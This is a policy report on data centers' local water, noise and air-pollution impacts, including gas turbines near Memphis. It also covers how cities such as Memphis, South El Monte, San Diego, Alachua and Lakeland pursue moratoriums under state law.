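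A developer who promises "closed-loop cooling" may be describing only the first stage of the cooling system. The owner of a 1 GW data center under construction in Lebanon, Indiana, says its closed-loop system will use no water for most of the year, but has reserved 8 million gallons a day for the hottest days.

Evaporation saves electricity because it can cool equipment below the outdoor air temperature. A dry cooler can't, so it needs faster fans or mechanical chillers on hot days. According to company disclosures, evaporation saves 10% to 35% of electricity in peak summer conditions. The saving over a full year is smaller. In Nevada, one company's mostly dry-cooled data center used 6.4% to 10.2% more electricity for the same computing than its data center that relied on evaporation.

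At that rate, replacing evaporative cooling with dry cooling at the 75 MW data center in the previous section would add 34,000 to 54,000 MWh of electricity use a year, as much as 3,200 to 5,100 homes use. A council that requires waterless cooling protects its water supply but increases demand on the grid, especially on hot afternoons.

### Water withdrawn, consumed and used at power plants

"Water use" can refer to withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes from the pipe or well, or to consumption, which is the part that doesn't come back, mainly because it evaporates. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) reports that the typical large data center consumed 74% of what it withdrew, compared with about 12% for US public water supplies overall. Withdrawal shows whether a town's pipes and treatment plant can meet the demand, while consumption matters more for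 the river or aquifer.

Power plants also use water to generate the data center's electricity. Studies put that consumption at 2.4 to 12 times the amount consumed on site. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, uses the figure of 12 to argue that power plants are the bigger issue. It also argues that new cooling systems need little or no water. The comparison is reasonable for a region's total water use, but it doesn't help a town work out whether its own system can supply a data center, because power plants mostly use water that isn't fit to drink and may take it from another watershed.

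### Water for a mid-sized data center

The industry's standard measure of water use is the liters a site consumes for each kilowatt-hour its computers use. Companies report most of the current figures themselves. Han and colleagues compiled 2024 reports from 12 operators and calculated averages of 0.55 liters for hyperscale companies and 0.65 for colocation companies. Individual operators ranged from 0.06 to 1.36.

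Modeled averages vary more widely, from 0.36 liters for all US data centers in 2023 to about 1.8 for AI data centers. The 2026 update by Smith and colleagues covers only electricity, so it doesn't resolve this difference. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a review funded by Amazon Web Services, found that seven of the 20 largest operators publish no rate. Amazon Web Services had the lowest rate among those that do.

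The 75 MW data center uses 526,000 MWh a year. At the colocation companies, cooling and other overhead add an average of 35% to what the computers use. At that rate, the computers in this data center use about 390,000 MWh a year. The table applies Han and colleagues' rates to that amount, with the same overhead for every design for simplicity.

| Cooling | Liters consumed per kWh | Consumed per year | Withdrawn per year | Withdrawn on an average day | Withdrawn on the peak day |
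|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 1.2 | 124 million gallons | 165 million gallons | 450,000 gallons | 1.1 million gallons |
| Average colocation rate | 0.65 | 67 million gallons | 85 million gallons | 230,000 gallons | 1.0 million gallons |
| Dry coolers with evaporation on hot days | 0.15 | 15 million gallons | 21 million gallons | 56,000 gallons | 370,000 gallons |

The peak-day figures are average withdrawal multiplied by 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5 respectively. The last design has the highest multiplier because it uses nearly all its water on a few hot days. A site with only dry coolers would need little water except for restrooms and humidity control.

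As of March 2026, Norwalk, Iowa, a city of about 15,000 people, had set aside 650,000 gallons of water a day for new large industrial users. The version with cooling towers would fit within that reserve on an average day but would need 1.7 times the reserve on its peak day. The version with occasional evaporation has a yearly total that looks modest, but it would take more than half the reserve on its peak day.

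Utility records confirm that real sites have such peaks. In its busiest month, one hyperscale data center in Iowa used 4.3 times its monthly average. Combined demand from data centers served by Prince William Water in Virginia was 10 times the average on the peak day of 2024. A Wisconsin project that expects to average 23,000 gallons a day asked for 700,000.

Meeting peak water demand can be expensive. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer requested about 6 million gallons a day, which the existing system couldn't supply. Unless the county finds outside money, water rates could rise 33% over two years to pay for an expansion that would also serve other growth. In Leesburg, Virginia, by contrast, a technology company agreed to pay $25 million for water and sewer improvements in return for about 640,000 gallons a day.

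Industry groups often say that most data centers use no more water than a large office building. Cooley and Shimabuku tested this against reports from 65 facilities. The median facility withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, compared with an average of 18,000 for a large office building, and 91% of the facilities exceeded that average. Their sample consists of big technology companies' sites around the world, and the office figure dates from 2012. The industry's claim comes from a state study of Virginia, where many data centers use dry cooling. It may well be true there, but it may not apply to a project elsewhere that uses cooling towers.

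### How to measure data center noise

Fans, chillers and transformers run day and night, while backup generators add noise during tests and outages. Sound meters measure sound in decibels, and an increase of 10 decibels sounds roughly twice as loud. Most local limits use the dB(A) scale, which gives less weight to low-pitched sound than the dB(C) scale does.

That choice matters because most of the well-described complaints are about a steady, low hum. For example, a fan with six blades turning 1,180 times a minute produces a tone at 118 hertz. Low tones travel far, bend around barriers and pass through walls more easily than high ones, so people can still hear a site in bed when it meets a dB(A) limit. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) recommends also measuring dB(C) and individual frequencies. A German standard treats a gap of around 20 decibels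 between the dB(C) and dB(A) readings as a sign that dB(A) alone is inadequate.

Local noise limits vary. North Tonawanda, New York, allows 50 decibels overnight. Loudoun County, Virginia, allows 55 dB(A). A county supervisor there saw readings of 51 to 53 at a home's property line near a Vantage site that runs on gas turbines, but nearby residents still report a hum and vibration. Prince William County, also in Virginia, has moved toward limits on low-frequency sound. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) lists a nighttime benchmark of 45 decibels, but that is for road traffic.

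Noise readings from data centers are often weak evidence. Bray and Dominici found reported levels from 39 to over 70 dB(A), measured at different distances and often with consumer meters, and they warn against averaging them. Sites mostly enter the public record because someone complained, so quiet ones are probably underrepresented. Bray and Dominici also found no studies of the health of people exposed to data center noise. Research on other low-frequency noise consistently links it to annoyance, with weaker evidence for poor sleep. Annoyance is a well-supported concern, but claims that data center noise causes illness are still speculative.

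### North Tonawanda's noise dispute

Digi Power X runs a cryptocurrency mine on the site of a gas power plant on Erie Avenue in North Tonawanda, and wants to convert the mine into an AI data center. Crypto mines do different work from data centers, but both have racks of computers that need constant cooling, so the dispute is relevant.

Residents first sued to overturn the city's approval. A judge dismissed the case because the residents lacked standing but suggested that the company reduce the noise, according to *Judge Tells Crypto Plant to Quiet Down*. The company, then called Digihost, said it had "acted swiftly" to address the problem.

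In 2025, police measured the sound with newer equipment and wrote four citations. BTPM NPR (2025) reported that the judge didn't rule at the August hearing. Audacy's *North Tonawanda residents voice frustrations over Digihost factory* reported that the mayor and city attorney were also considering decibel limits for low-frequency industrial noise. Neighbors filed a class action in April 2026. One neighbor told WKBW that the noise had gone on for about four years and woke his wife at night (*'It's very loud'*).

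*North Tonawanda approves one-year moratorium extension amid AI facility concerns* (Kassahun, 2026) reported that the council extended its moratorium by a year in June. The extension gives the city time to study the conversion but doesn't make the existing machines quieter. That summer, a reporter for WKBW's *WNY weighs AI data center expansion* used a phone app to measure just over 60 decibels from across the street after 11 p.m. A phone isn't a calibrated meter, but a reading 10 decibels over the limit is a good reason to measure again with one. The company didn't respond to the station.

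Other noise disputes have also gone to court. In Dowagiac, Michigan, residents sued over a constant whine from a former crypto mine. The operator was fined under the local ordinance and offered to buy nearby homes, according to Tom's Hardware's *'It sounds like someone set up a vacuum'*. Residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, allege that a hum from a Microsoft data center is hurting property values. Freedman (2026), in *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances*, describes the hum as hard to measure.

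Operators reply that residents' meters are unreliable and that engineers can fix the noise. Both points have some support. At Amazon's site beside the Great Oak neighborhood in Prince William County, new fans cut readings by about 10 decibels, from 58–65 to 48–55 dB(A), though low tones remained after part of the work was done. Liquid cooling could help more because it needs less moving air. Bray and Dominici put the difference between the noisiest and quietest cooling equipment at 15 to 30 decibels, but nobody has compared working sites. Dealing with noise before construction is much cheaper than fixing it later. The community's cost estimate for the Great Oak work was $30 million.

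### Diesel backup generators

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which harm the lungs. Backup generators are off most of the time, so their yearly pollution depends mainly on how long operators run them for tests and outages. The capacity in an air permit is a poor guide to that pollution. One campus in Leesburg has state approval for about 314 MW of diesel generators, but Han and colleagues estimate that these generators back up only 126 MW of computing, because operators install spares.

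*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have rarely measured the air that people near data centers breathe, so there is little direct evidence for or against fears about a particular set of diesel generators. An official can ask for the planned testing hours, the permitted maximum, the pollution controls and the distance to the nearest home. The worst case is a long regional outage, when every generator in a cluster of data centers may run at once.

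### Gas turbines near Memphis

On-site gas turbines are a different problem because they can run continuously. Developers install them to avoid waiting years for a grid connection. xAI, now SpaceXAI, powers its Colossus 2 data center in Memphis with turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The temporary fleet reached about 1.8 GW in July 2026, and *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) counts 69 turbines by August.

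The main way to clean the exhaust is selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which uses a catalyst to remove around 90% of the nitrogen oxides. Requirements to use it vary across xAI's sites.

| Site | Authorization | Pollution controls |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 2025 air permit | SCR on 15 turbines, with a limit of 2 parts per million |
| Temporary turbines, Southaven | State letter in July 2025; agreed order in July 2026, amended in September | No requirement for SCR or continuous emission monitoring |
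| Permanent power plant, Southaven | March 2026 air permit | SCR and continuous emission monitoring |

Mississippi treated the temporary turbines as mobile equipment, which exempted them from ordinary air permits. Under the amended order, most of the turbines without selective catalytic reduction must be removed between March and July 2027.

Qiang and colleagues compared satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide from April to July 2026 with those from the same hours and dates in the previous two years. Within about 3 miles of the turbines, nitrogen dioxide rose by about half of its earlier level, relative to the surrounding area. The increase grew as xAI added turbines, and it extended downwind. None of the 15 other cities in the same satellite scans had a significant increase, and two nearby power plants emitted far too little to explain the one near the turbines. The separate study that counted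 the turbines also detected the emissions, though it used one of the same satellite instruments.

About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Two-thirds are in Tennessee, and 76% are Black. The satellites measure all the gas between the ground and several miles up, not the concentration that people breathe. The nearest recently active regulatory monitor for nitrogen dioxide is about 16 miles away, outside the area. The evidence that the turbines polluted the air over these neighborhoods is strong, but these data don't measure residents' exposure.

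Using a model, Qiang and colleagues estimate that the fleet emits about 1,900 metric tons of nitrogen oxides and causes about 4.4 premature deaths a year, with 82% of the deaths outside Mississippi. A different assumption about how pollution affects health raises the estimate to 8.5 deaths. Neither figure includes childhood asthma, ozone or the particles that turbines emit directly.

The civil rights group NAACP sued in April 2026 over 27 turbines that it says xAI built and ran without the required permits. The lawsuit alleges emissions of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year (Tom's Hardware, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*). The nitrogen oxides figure is more than double Qiang and colleagues' estimate. In October, a federal judge rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit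 Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). xAI's motion to dismiss also failed (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). These rulings let the case continue but don't establish that xAI broke the law.

The industry's best argument for temporary turbines is that they supply power quickly. Federal rules set looser pollution limits for them, partly because commenters said that selective catalytic reduction (SCR) was too complex for such equipment. But 14 mobile units in the Southaven fleet already have SCR, and Qiang and colleagues estimate that fitting it to the rest would prevent 88% of the deaths. Over a stay of one or two years, SCR costs more than the harm it prevents, but over a new turbine's 30-year life its benefits are about 1.5 times its cost. This helps explain why a company might skip SCR at a temporary site even if the turbine will later run elsewhere.

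Per megawatt-hour, nitrogen oxides from the on-site turbine fleet do about 3.6 times as much damage to health as those from the regional grid. The total damage is about equal once sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, because the grid still has coal plants. With selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on every turbine, on-site power would do less damage than the grid.

The Memphis City Council's October moratorium can't stop these turbines, because they are in Mississippi. A council near a state or county line may need to negotiate with its neighbors or take part in their permit hearings.

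### Which harms depend on size and which on distance

Water demand grows with a data center's computing load, but the cooling method can matter more than size. In the table above, the same 75 MW site withdraws eight times as much water a year with cooling towers as with dry coolers and occasional evaporation. Moving the site farther from homes does not reduce demand on the water system if the site still draws from it.

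Noise depends much more on distance. At a Microsoft data center in Australia, consultants measured an enclosed diesel generator at 75 to 77 dB(A) from about 3 feet away and 52 to 58 dB(A) at distances of 65 to 200 feet. Low-pitched hums fade less over long distances than higher-pitched sounds, so a setback that works for a generator may not be enough for a large bank of fans.

The harm from turbine pollution depends on both distance and total emissions. In Southaven, the increase in nitrogen dioxide halved within about 2.4 miles of the turbines, so placing turbines farther from homes protects the nearest residents. The fine particles that form later spread much farther, and in the model half of the deaths occur more than about 95 miles away. The number of deaths depends mainly on total emissions. At the modeled rate for Southaven, 75 MW of turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR)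 would cause about one premature death every four years.

A moratorium that applies only above a certain number of megawatts can cover the largest water users and turbine fleets, but it may miss a small building with loud fans next to apartments. Complaints aren't limited to the largest projects. Residents of Elyria-Swansea in Denver have objected to CoreSite's project, whose first building is only 18 MW.

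## Weighing jobs, tax revenue and public opinion: the Memphis vote

A moratorium delays some construction work and tax revenue if developers wait for it to end, but the city loses much more if they build somewhere else. Memphis argued over this from August to October 2026. All 13 council members voted for a one-year moratorium at first reading, but the council split 6–6 on the final vote and adopted a 135-day pause instead.

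### The case against a pause

The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that helped bring SpaceXAI to the city, asked the council to vote no. In a statement in the Memphis Flyer, the chamber argued that many communities oppose data centers because they lack the power, water or infrastructure to support them, but that Memphis has all three. It said a moratorium would give up the city's bargaining power when its position was strongest. The chamber also said it was committed to making sure any new data centers invested in the community.

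Building trades unions have a more direct interest. In Lansing, Michigan, Jason Brown of UA Local 333, which represents plumbers and pipefitters, told the city council that a moratorium could hurt the local economy. Some residents worried that developers would go to other cities, according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). The council voted 7–1 for a 182-day moratorium anyway. The debate had started over a downtown data center planned by the AI company Deep Green, which withdrew the plan in April, before the council had seen a draft moratorium. The moratorium didn't cause the withdrawal, although months of argument over the project may have contributed to it.

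Other critics accept a pause but want a short one. Phil Lakin, a city councilor in Tulsa, Oklahoma, suggested 90 days because a longer delay might harm the city's economic opportunities, and said the council could extend it. Another councilor, Jackie Dutton, wanted an indefinite moratorium, according to OK Energy Today's *Tulsa adopts moratorium on new data centers* (2026). The council voted unanimously for a pause that could last through the end of the year. It exempted the first two phases of Project Anthem, a large data center project already under way, and this exemption reduced the immediate economic cost.

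### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Nineteen people urged the Tulsa council to approve the moratorium, and low long-term job creation was among their reasons, according to Morgan's *Tulsa City Council votes to approve moratorium on data center construction*. This doesn't contradict the unions, because a data center needs many electricians, pipefitters and other workers to build it but far fewer people to run it.

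One way to compare construction jobs with permanent jobs is to count job-years, each of which is one person employed for one year. Suppose a project employs an average of 1,000 people during 18 months of construction and 50 people after it opens. Construction provides 1,500 job-years, and the permanent jobs would take 30 years to provide as many. A council should ask for the two figures separately, because a developer's promise of "1,050 jobs" would combine jobs that last 18 months with jobs that last decades.

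A city's residents may get few of the construction jobs if contractors bring in crews from elsewhere. Jana Swearengen-Washington, who chairs the Memphis council and sponsored the moratorium, wanted to use the pause to seek hiring commitments and training programs. A city can put both in a development agreement, but it has little leverage to demand them if the project is allowed by right.

### What a pause costs in tax revenue

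Memphis has an agreement to spend 25% of the tax revenue from SpaceXAI's Colossus data center on communities within five miles of it. The council's agenda proposed dividing $3.3 million from fiscal year 2026 among nine projects, according to West Kentucky Star's *Memphis rejects data center moratorium in favor of 135-day review*. The largest share, $1.4 million, would go to home repairs and other housing needs, and $500,000 would pay workers to clean up the neighborhood.

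The reporting doesn't make clear whether the $3.3 million is the 25% share or the total. If it is the share, Colossus produced about $13 million in tax revenue that year, or roughly $22 for each of the city's roughly 600,000 residents; if it is the total, the figure is closer to $5 each. The calculation below uses the higher figure, which is more favorable to opponents of the moratorium.

Suppose another data center would pay $13 million a year, and a moratorium delays its opening by the full length of the pause.

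| Length of pause | Tax revenue delayed |
|---|---|
| 135 days | $4.8 million |
| 12 months | $13 million |
| 18 months | $19.5 million |

The actual cost would be lower if the developer wasn't ready to apply on the first day, or would have spent part of the delay waiting for power anyway. It would be much higher if the developer left. Losing $13 million a year for 20 years is a loss of $260 million, before adjusting for inflation or the equipment's declining taxable value. On these assumptions, a 5% chance of losing the project has the same expected cost as a certain one-year delay.

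The main question is therefore how likely developers are to leave. If few places have the power and water that Memphis has, as the chamber argues, developers have more reason to wait, which partly weakens the chamber's case. SpaceXAI also owned the land for another data center that Musk had announced in Whitehaven, a Memphis neighborhood. A company still comparing cities can leave more easily. But AI companies are in a hurry. SpaceXAI installed temporary gas turbines rather than wait for a grid connection, so even a short delay might affect where it builds next.

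Turning projects away can also leave a city worse off if they move nearby. If a moratorium pushed the next project across the state line to Southaven, Memphis could lose the property tax and still get some of the pollution, as it already does from the turbines there. This argument is weaker against pausing projects whose main harms, such as noise, would stay close to the site.

Gross tax revenue also overstates what a city gains. In Port Washington, for example, some of the new tax revenue will repay Vantage for infrastructure. Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. Before relying on a revenue estimate, a council should ask how much will be left each year after tax breaks, repayments and the cost of public services. It should also ask how that amount will change as the equipment ages, and how much of it will go to the city rather than the county, schools or state.

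### Public opinion and political parties

*The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) describes a debate that cuts across party lines and has produced unexpected alliances. Voters favored tighter controls in nearly all of the local ballot measures decided by early November. But those measures differed in what they proposed, and the votes took place where data centers were already controversial, so the results don't show what share of Americans would support a moratorium.

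Public hearings are even weaker evidence of what residents think, because people who feel strongly are more likely to attend. A large crowd came to support the longer moratorium in Memphis, but that doesn't show how the rest of the city felt. If a council commissions a poll, the question should describe the actual proposal. "Should the city pause new data centers for six months while it writes rules?" may get a very different answer from "Should the city ban data centers?", and mentioning jobs or electricity bills could also change the answer.

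### How the Memphis council reached 135 days

Council member JB Smiley Jr. proposed the moratorium after learning from social media that SpaceXAI was already building a fourth data center, according to *Memphis weighs data center moratorium in city Musk’s xAI calls ‘home’* (Wittenberg, 2026). The ordinance would have stopped the city from issuing building permits or site plans for new data centers, but it would not have applied to the company's existing ones. *City Council talks data center pause and votes on new MATA board* (Dries, 2026) reported that the city would use the yearlong moratorium to write data center rules into its development code.

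An ordinance in Memphis needs three votes. Blackmore (2026) reported in *Memphis Wants to Hit Pause on Musk’s Data Center Boom* that the first vote on the moratorium was unanimous.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 18 | One-year moratorium, first vote | Passed with all 13 members in favor |
| September 1 | One-year moratorium, second vote | Passed |
| Early October | Third vote scheduled | Postponed |
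| October 20 | Longer moratorium, third vote | Failed, 6–6 |
| October 20 | 135-day pause | Passed, 7–5 |

Supporters said the city had no rules on how close data centers could be to homes and schools, how much noise they could make or what they owed the community. Protect Our Aquifer, an environmental group, described the moratorium as 12 months to write rules that should already have existed. It wanted minimum standards for water sources, air pollution and public notice. It also wanted voting seats for affected residents alongside outside experts, presumably on a body that would help write the rules. Council member Janika White asked at the first committee discussion whether a moratorium could expose the city to lawsuits.

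Daily Memphian's *Fight about data center pause builds at City Hall* (2026) reports that opposition within the council grew before the second vote, when two members proposed their own regulatory frameworks. One of them, Philip Spinosa Jr., wanted to regulate new data centers without stopping them. He compared the AI boom to the space race and said the city hadn't used its leverage "to benefit the entire community." The council's attorney, Allan Wade, said that adopting a framework would make the moratorium unnecessary and that the city couldn't extend a moratorium indefinitely.

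Wade's point makes sense if a moratorium is meant to give a city time to write rules, but the two sides also disagreed about what the rules should do. Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, who co-sponsored the moratorium, objected that Spinosa's framework didn't address the fact that all the data centers built in Memphis so far were in Black neighborhoods. His proposal included some protections for neighbors but nothing to keep new sites out of those areas, according to Word In Black's *Memphis May Pause Its AI Boom Then Start It Right Back Up* (2026). Limits on emissions and noise can reduce the harm from a data center, but they don't change who lives next to it. Spending a quarter of the tax revenue nearby partly compensates those neighborhoods without giving them a say in where the next data center is built.

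The council was due to take its final vote in early October. The moratorium was first on an agenda of more than 30 items, but the council delayed the vote again. Police and City Hall security cleared the chamber, and the council canceled the rest of the meeting, according to the Daily Memphian's *Anger erupts at City Hall as data center pause vote pushed*. Gainor and Reiss's *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* (2026) also reports a fist fight at City Hall.

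Two weeks later the longer moratorium failed on a tie. *Community Members React to Failed Data Center Moratorium Vote* (Johnson, 2026) confirmed that the council then passed the 135-day pause. If the same 12 members voted both times, at least one who had opposed the longer moratorium supported the shorter one. A shorter pause may therefore be a useful fallback for a council that is one vote short.

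Rhonda Logan, a council member, said the council could control only land use, and that Musk was able to build in Memphis because the site already had industrial zoning. Johnathan Isom, cofounder of the community group Young Minds United, acknowledged that data centers could bring jobs and investment but asked for time to study the risks to air, water and electricity.

News reports differ on how long the defeated moratorium would have lasted. The August proposal was for one year, and on the morning of the final vote Gainor (2026), in *After a city council meeting on data centers devolved into chaos*, still described it as "up to a year". After the vote, Gainor and Reiss reported 18 months, as did West Kentucky Star. CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* and Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*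 (2026) reported one year, while Daily Memphian's *City Council votes down data center pause* described the measure as indefinite. A late amendment from 12 to 18 months would explain most of these differences, so 18 months is somewhat more likely. Only the council's minutes or the ordinance's final text can settle the question.

The 135-day moratorium may not be long enough to change the zoning. The council took nine weeks to pass the moratorium, from first vote to last. If new zoning rules took as long, the council would need to hold the first vote by about the end of December to finish before the moratorium ends in early March 2027. Unless it extends the moratorium, the council would have roughly ten weeks after the October vote to draft the rules and consult residents.

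## Passing a moratorium under state law: South El Monte and Alachua

Memphis needed three votes over nine weeks to pass its moratorium. South El Monte, a small city in Los Angeles County, passed one in a single evening on October 6, 2026, but California law limited it to 45 days. The night before, the city of Alachua, Florida, held the first of two votes on a 12-month moratorium. Most of these differences come from state law, because a local government can pause development only in the way its state allows. If a council uses the wrong procedure, a court can throw out the moratorium and leave the old code in force.

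### The usual steps

1. Find the legal authority. Some states have a statute written for moratoriums. Elsewhere a council relies on its home rule or general zoning powers.
2. Write the findings, which are statements of fact in the ordinance that explain why the pause is needed. Local facts, such as a letter from the water utility about peak capacity, are the easiest to defend.
3. Publish notice. State law usually sets how many days in advance, where, and what the notice must describe.
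4. Hold the public hearing.
5. Vote. Many states require two readings on separate days, and some require more than a simple majority.
6. Set the effective date. An ordinary ordinance may take effect weeks after the final vote, and a developer can file an application in the meantime. An urgency ordinance closes that gap by taking effect at once.

### California's 45-day law

Section 65858 of California's Government Code lets a city or county pass an "interim ordinance" without the notice and hearings that a zoning change normally needs. It sets four main conditions:

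- The ordinance can prohibit only uses that may conflict with a plan or zoning proposal that the local government is considering, studying or intends to study within a reasonable time.
- Four-fifths of the council must vote for it. That means four votes on a five-member council, eight of nine in San Diego and nine of eleven in San Jose.
- The ordinance must include findings that there is a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, and that approving more permits would result in that threat.
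- It expires 45 days after adoption.

The council can extend the ordinance by 10 months and 15 days, then by one more year. Each extension needs public notice, a hearing and another four-fifths vote. A council that gave notice and held a hearing before its first vote can instead extend once, by 22 months and 15 days. The maximum is two years either way. Ten days before each expiration, the council must issue a written report on what it has done about the problem. After the two years, it can adopt a new ordinance only in response to different circumstances.

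Memphis's 7–5 vote would have failed in California, where a 13-member council would need 11 votes. A California council that meets this threshold can adopt a moratorium the same night.

### South El Monte's two ordinances

No one was developing a data center in South El Monte when the council voted. *South El Monte Puts 45 Day Moratorium on Data Center* (Greenspon, 2026) reports that some residents were worried about the site of the Lexington-Gallatin Warehouse, a project the city had recently rejected. The developer, Magellan Value Partners, still owned the land. Amy Smith, who spoke in favor of the moratorium, pointed to a battery storage unit that had exploded in nearby La Verne a few weeks earlier, forcing evacuations and keeping students at some schools indoors.

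The council unanimously passed two urgency ordinances, one for data centers and one for battery storage. It planned to consider banning both at a later meeting.

Cherie Cabral, a spokesperson for the Western Steel Council and the California Construction Labor Management Trust, told the council that the moratorium would be illegal because neither use posed a current and immediate threat. She objected to a statement, apparently from the draft findings, that data centers "can create a constant hum that could be audible." Frankie Jimenez of Iron Workers Local 416 accepted that data centers might need more safeguards but said the city could write them through its normal planning process.

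Cabral's objection has some support in case law. In *California Charter Schools Association v. City of Huntington Park* (2019), a state appeals court struck down a moratorium on new charter schools. Huntington Park had relied on inquiries, requests and meetings with people who wanted to open schools, and the court held that these weren't a current and immediate threat. South El Monte had an empty site and no known inquiry about a data center. Its battery ordinance looks stronger because of the La Verne fire, but a challenger could ask which battery project the city was about to approve. Passing the two ordinances separately was sensible, since a court could strike down one and leave the other.

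Jimenez's alternative would avoid the threat finding, but it leaves the old code in force while the city writes new rules. This is a small risk if nobody is ready to apply, but a much larger one if the code allows data centers by right and a developer already owns a site.

A lawsuit over a 45-day ordinance may not reach a ruling before the ordinance expires. Weak findings matter more when a city extends the ordinance, because the extension can last long enough for a developer to sue and win. South El Monte's written report was due around November 10, and the first 45 days ended on about November 20. News coverage doesn't show whether the council extended the moratorium.

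### San Diego, San Jose and other California cities

San Diego had a more immediate reason to act, because a local developer had floated the idea of building a data center at a Navy site near Old Town. About a week later, on October 27, the council unanimously passed a 45-day moratorium on permitting, approval and development within city limits, according to KESQ's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). KPBS's *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026) quotes Mayor Todd Gloria calling the vote a "ratification" of the moratorium, which suggests that he had already announced a pause.

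San Diego could face the same argument as Huntington Park, because a developer's idea is still some way from an application. The moratorium may also be weakest at the site that prompted it. Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, and it is less clear how far zoning binds a private company that leases federal land.

San Jose enacted its temporary ban on November 17 while it writes new standards (Menconi, 2026, *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*). Commerce, a city near Los Angeles, had passed an urgency ordinance in August, which *City of Commerce Approves Temporary Ban on Data Center Development* (2026) describes as prohibiting the approval of land-use permits, entitlements or agreements. That wording is legally safer than a ban on applications because a California appeals court held in *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior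 Court* (1999) that section 65858 lets a city stop approving applications but not stop processing them.

Whittier's 45-day moratorium covers data centers, car washes, massage parlors and detention centers (Gonzalez, 2026, *Whittier approves moratorium on data centers, car washes*). Combining them takes fewer votes, but the city needs findings that support a pause on each use, and evidence about a data center's water use doesn't justify a pause on massage parlors.

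| City | Vote in 2026 | First 45 days end | Position on December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | August 11 | September 25 | Expired unless the council extended it |
| South El Monte | October 6 | November 20 | Expired unless the council extended it |
| San Diego | October 27 | December 11 | In its first 45 days |
| Whittier | Late October | Mid-December | In its first 45 days |
| San Jose | November 17 | January 1, 2027, if the council used section 65858 | In force |

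Each date is 45 days from the vote, which leaves a council little time to extend the first ordinance. San Diego's written report is due around December 1, and the council needs a noticed hearing and eight votes by December 11 to extend the moratorium. A California council should set a date for the extension hearing on the night it passes the first ordinance.

### Florida's two readings and Alachua's first vote

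Florida has no general moratorium statute like California's, so its cities rely on home rule and on the state planning law that requires them to regulate land use. A simple majority is usually enough to pass a moratorium, and the moratorium has no fixed 45-day limit, but the procedure takes longer than in California.

Florida law requires a city to read an ordinance on two separate days and publish notice at least 10 days before adopting it. An ordinance that changes which uses a zone allows generally needs two advertised hearings, at least 10 days apart. Many ordinances also need a business impact estimate, a short public statement of what the measure would cost local businesses. A city can pass an emergency ordinance without notice by a two-thirds vote, but it cannot use one to change which uses a zone allows, so passing a moratorium this way is risky.

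Madison County followed similar steps. Its July 8 agenda packet included the public notice, the business impact estimate and a marked-up draft, according to WWALS's *Datacenter Moratorium Proposed* (2026). Commissioners held the second reading on July 22 and passed the moratorium 4–0.

Developers can file applications while a county works through these steps, so Pasco County made its 12-month moratorium retroactive to May 27, the day it first advertised the hearing (Cotey, 2026, *Pasco unanimously passes moratorium on data centers*). Florida courts have let local governments apply a pending zoning change to applications filed after they advertised the change, under a doctrine called zoning in progress.

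Alachua, a small city near Gainesville, took three attempts to reach a first reading. The city was revising its comprehensive plan, the long-range document that its zoning must follow, and the draft listed data centers as an allowable industrial use. Sierra Club's *If Alachua Doesn’t Ban Data Centers, It Is Opening the Door* (2026) urged residents to ask the planning board on September 8 to remove data centers from the list. It argued that once the plan allowed them, the debate would be only about where and under what conditions.

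On September 14, Alachua Vice Mayor Jennifer Ringersen moved for a 12-month pause on data center permits. Mayor Walter Welch abruptly ended consideration of the motion, according to The Independent Florida Alligator's *Alachua City Commission unofficially tables data center discussion* (2026). The city then canceled a second meeting because three of the five commissioners, including Welch, were absent (The Independent Florida Alligator, *Alachua City Commission cancels second data center meeting*, 2026). Ringersen's motion probably couldn't have created a binding moratorium even if it had passed. The commission could have used it to direct staff to draft one, but adopting the moratorium would still have required an ordinance, notice and two readings.

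*Alachua City Commission approves first reading of 12-month moratorium on data centers* (Rodriguez-Escamilla, 2026) reports that commissioners approved the first reading on October 5 by a near-unanimous vote, and that some residents who had studied the agenda were concerned about the ordinance's wording. That vote didn't make the moratorium law, and the outcome of the second reading isn't clear from news coverage. Anyone listing Alachua among the communities with a moratorium would need to check its status first.

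The city is also easy to confuse with the county around it. Alachua County says its current plan and land development code don't allow large data centers, because no zoning district lists them and they aren't similar to any listed use. A government with such a code may not need a moratorium, but it needs to be confident in that reading, since a developer could argue that a data center is similar to a warehouse or another permitted use.

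### What a Florida ordinance contains

Lakeland, a Florida city with its own electric utility, passed a data center moratorium. City of Lakeland's *Proposed Ordinance No. 26-018* (2026) starts with the city's home rule powers, then states that the existing code doesn't classify data centers as a separate use or have standards for them. It finds that staff need time for technical analysis, drafting, notice and hearings, and it cites two court decisions that allowed temporary pauses.

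The ordinance bars the city from accepting, processing, reviewing or approving applications for 12 months. It also covers projects outside the city limits that would use Lakeland's electricity or water. Staff must use the time to review the plan and code, and the ordinance lists what they may study, from backup generators to the tax base. The list helps show that the city is using the pause to write rules rather than to avoid a decision.

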